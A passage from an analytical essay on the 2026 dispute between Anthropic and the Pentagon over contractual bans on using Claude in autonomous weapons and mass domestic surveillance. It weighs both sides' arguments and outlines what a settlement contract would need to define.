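Anthropic argues first that it knows its product. Claude makes mistakes, sometimes in ways its developers do not expect, and a mistake in a weapon that chooses its own targets could kill civilians or American troops. Amodei wrote that such systems cannot be relied on for "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Manufacturers of other dangerous products also tell customers which uses those products are not fit for.

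The Pentagon can answer that a warning would be enough. It has its own rules for testing autonomous weapons, which the OpenAI agreement cites, and it knows more than Anthropic about combat and the risks of not having such a weapon when an enemy does. If testing showed that Claude was ready, or that it made fewer errors than a frightened 20-year-old soldier, a contractual ban would still prevent its use. The argument from unreliability therefore supports only a limit that ends when the technology improves.

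The case for the surveillance limit is stronger, because the problem gets worse as AI improves. Records on millions of people used to be of limited use because nobody had the staff to read them all. That shortage protected Americans' privacy even where the law did not. AI removes this protection, and a use can be lawful only because legislators never imagined it.

The Pentagon replies that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that it has no interest in it. If so, a ban would have restricted it very little. The reply also depends on what "surveillance" means. The Pentagon may not count the analysis of records it has lawfully bought, while Amodei plainly does, so both sides could sincerely oppose mass surveillance and still disagree about this practice. The Pentagon has a better argument from democracy, which is that Congress should decide whether the practice is acceptable.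 Anthropic can say that it has supported AI legislation too, and that it need not sell a tool for the purpose while Congress decides.

Finally, Anthropic argues that a company may set terms for its own product. It has never supplied a model without a usage policy, and the Pentagon accepted one for more than a year. The company considers the two limits part of the reason it exists. The Pentagon does not dispute in principle that Anthropic may refuse a sale, and Anthropic does not dispute that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree about what may follow a refusal, which is the part of the dispute the courts can decide.

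Neither side's case is strong enough to show that the other should have given in. The Pentagon has the stronger argument on missile defence, where a supplier's hesitation could be disastrous and humans may be too slow to do the job themselves. Anthropic has the stronger argument on bulk data, and the Pentagon's concession to OpenAI helps show why.

### What a settlement would have to specify

A new contract would first have to define surveillance. OpenAI's language of 2 March is the natural starting point, since the Pentagon has already accepted it. The two sides would need to add terms for information that Claude gathers on Americans by accident, such as whether the military must delete it and whether anyone may search it later. They would also have to decide whether the surveillance rule applies to the National Security Agency, which the OpenAI agreement leaves out and which reportedly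 already uses Mythos.

On weapons, the contract would have to define which systems count as autonomous and what a human must do. Approving each target is very different from switching on a missile defence battery that then fires by itself. The contract could list permitted defensive uses in advance, so that no officer has to call Anthropic. It could also tie the ban to test results or a review date, which would fit Anthropic's argument that the technology is not ready yet.

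The contract would need to say how changes in the law affect both limits. If it follows the law as it changes, Congress or the Pentagon could loosen the limits without asking Anthropic. If it applies the law as it stood at signing, it could still forbid something that Congress later permits, which is close to what the Pentagon calls a veto. One compromise would be to renegotiate the clause when the law changes and let either side leave after a notice period, with Claude continuing to work in the meantime.

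The government's remaining fear is about new versions of the model, so these need their own terms. Anthropic could promise to disclose every restriction it trains into a military model, give the Pentagon time to test each version, and keep the previous one available if a new one fails. Under the presidential memorandum of June, suppliers are already expected to get approval for material changes. A hidden restriction would still be possible, but it would be a clear breach of contract. The two sides would also have to choose between Anthropic's arrangement, in which the supplier sees nothing once it has delivered the model, and OpenAI's, in which the supplier watches for violations. Monitoring would make the limits easier to enforce but give the military less independence.

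Finally, Hegseth would have to withdraw or narrow the remaining designation before the Pentagon could buy what it had agreed to buy. He has less reason to do so since the appeals court upheld it on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

No new contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic appear to have become public since then, though private talks are possible. In March, Michael and Amodei were trading drafts five days before Anthropic sued.
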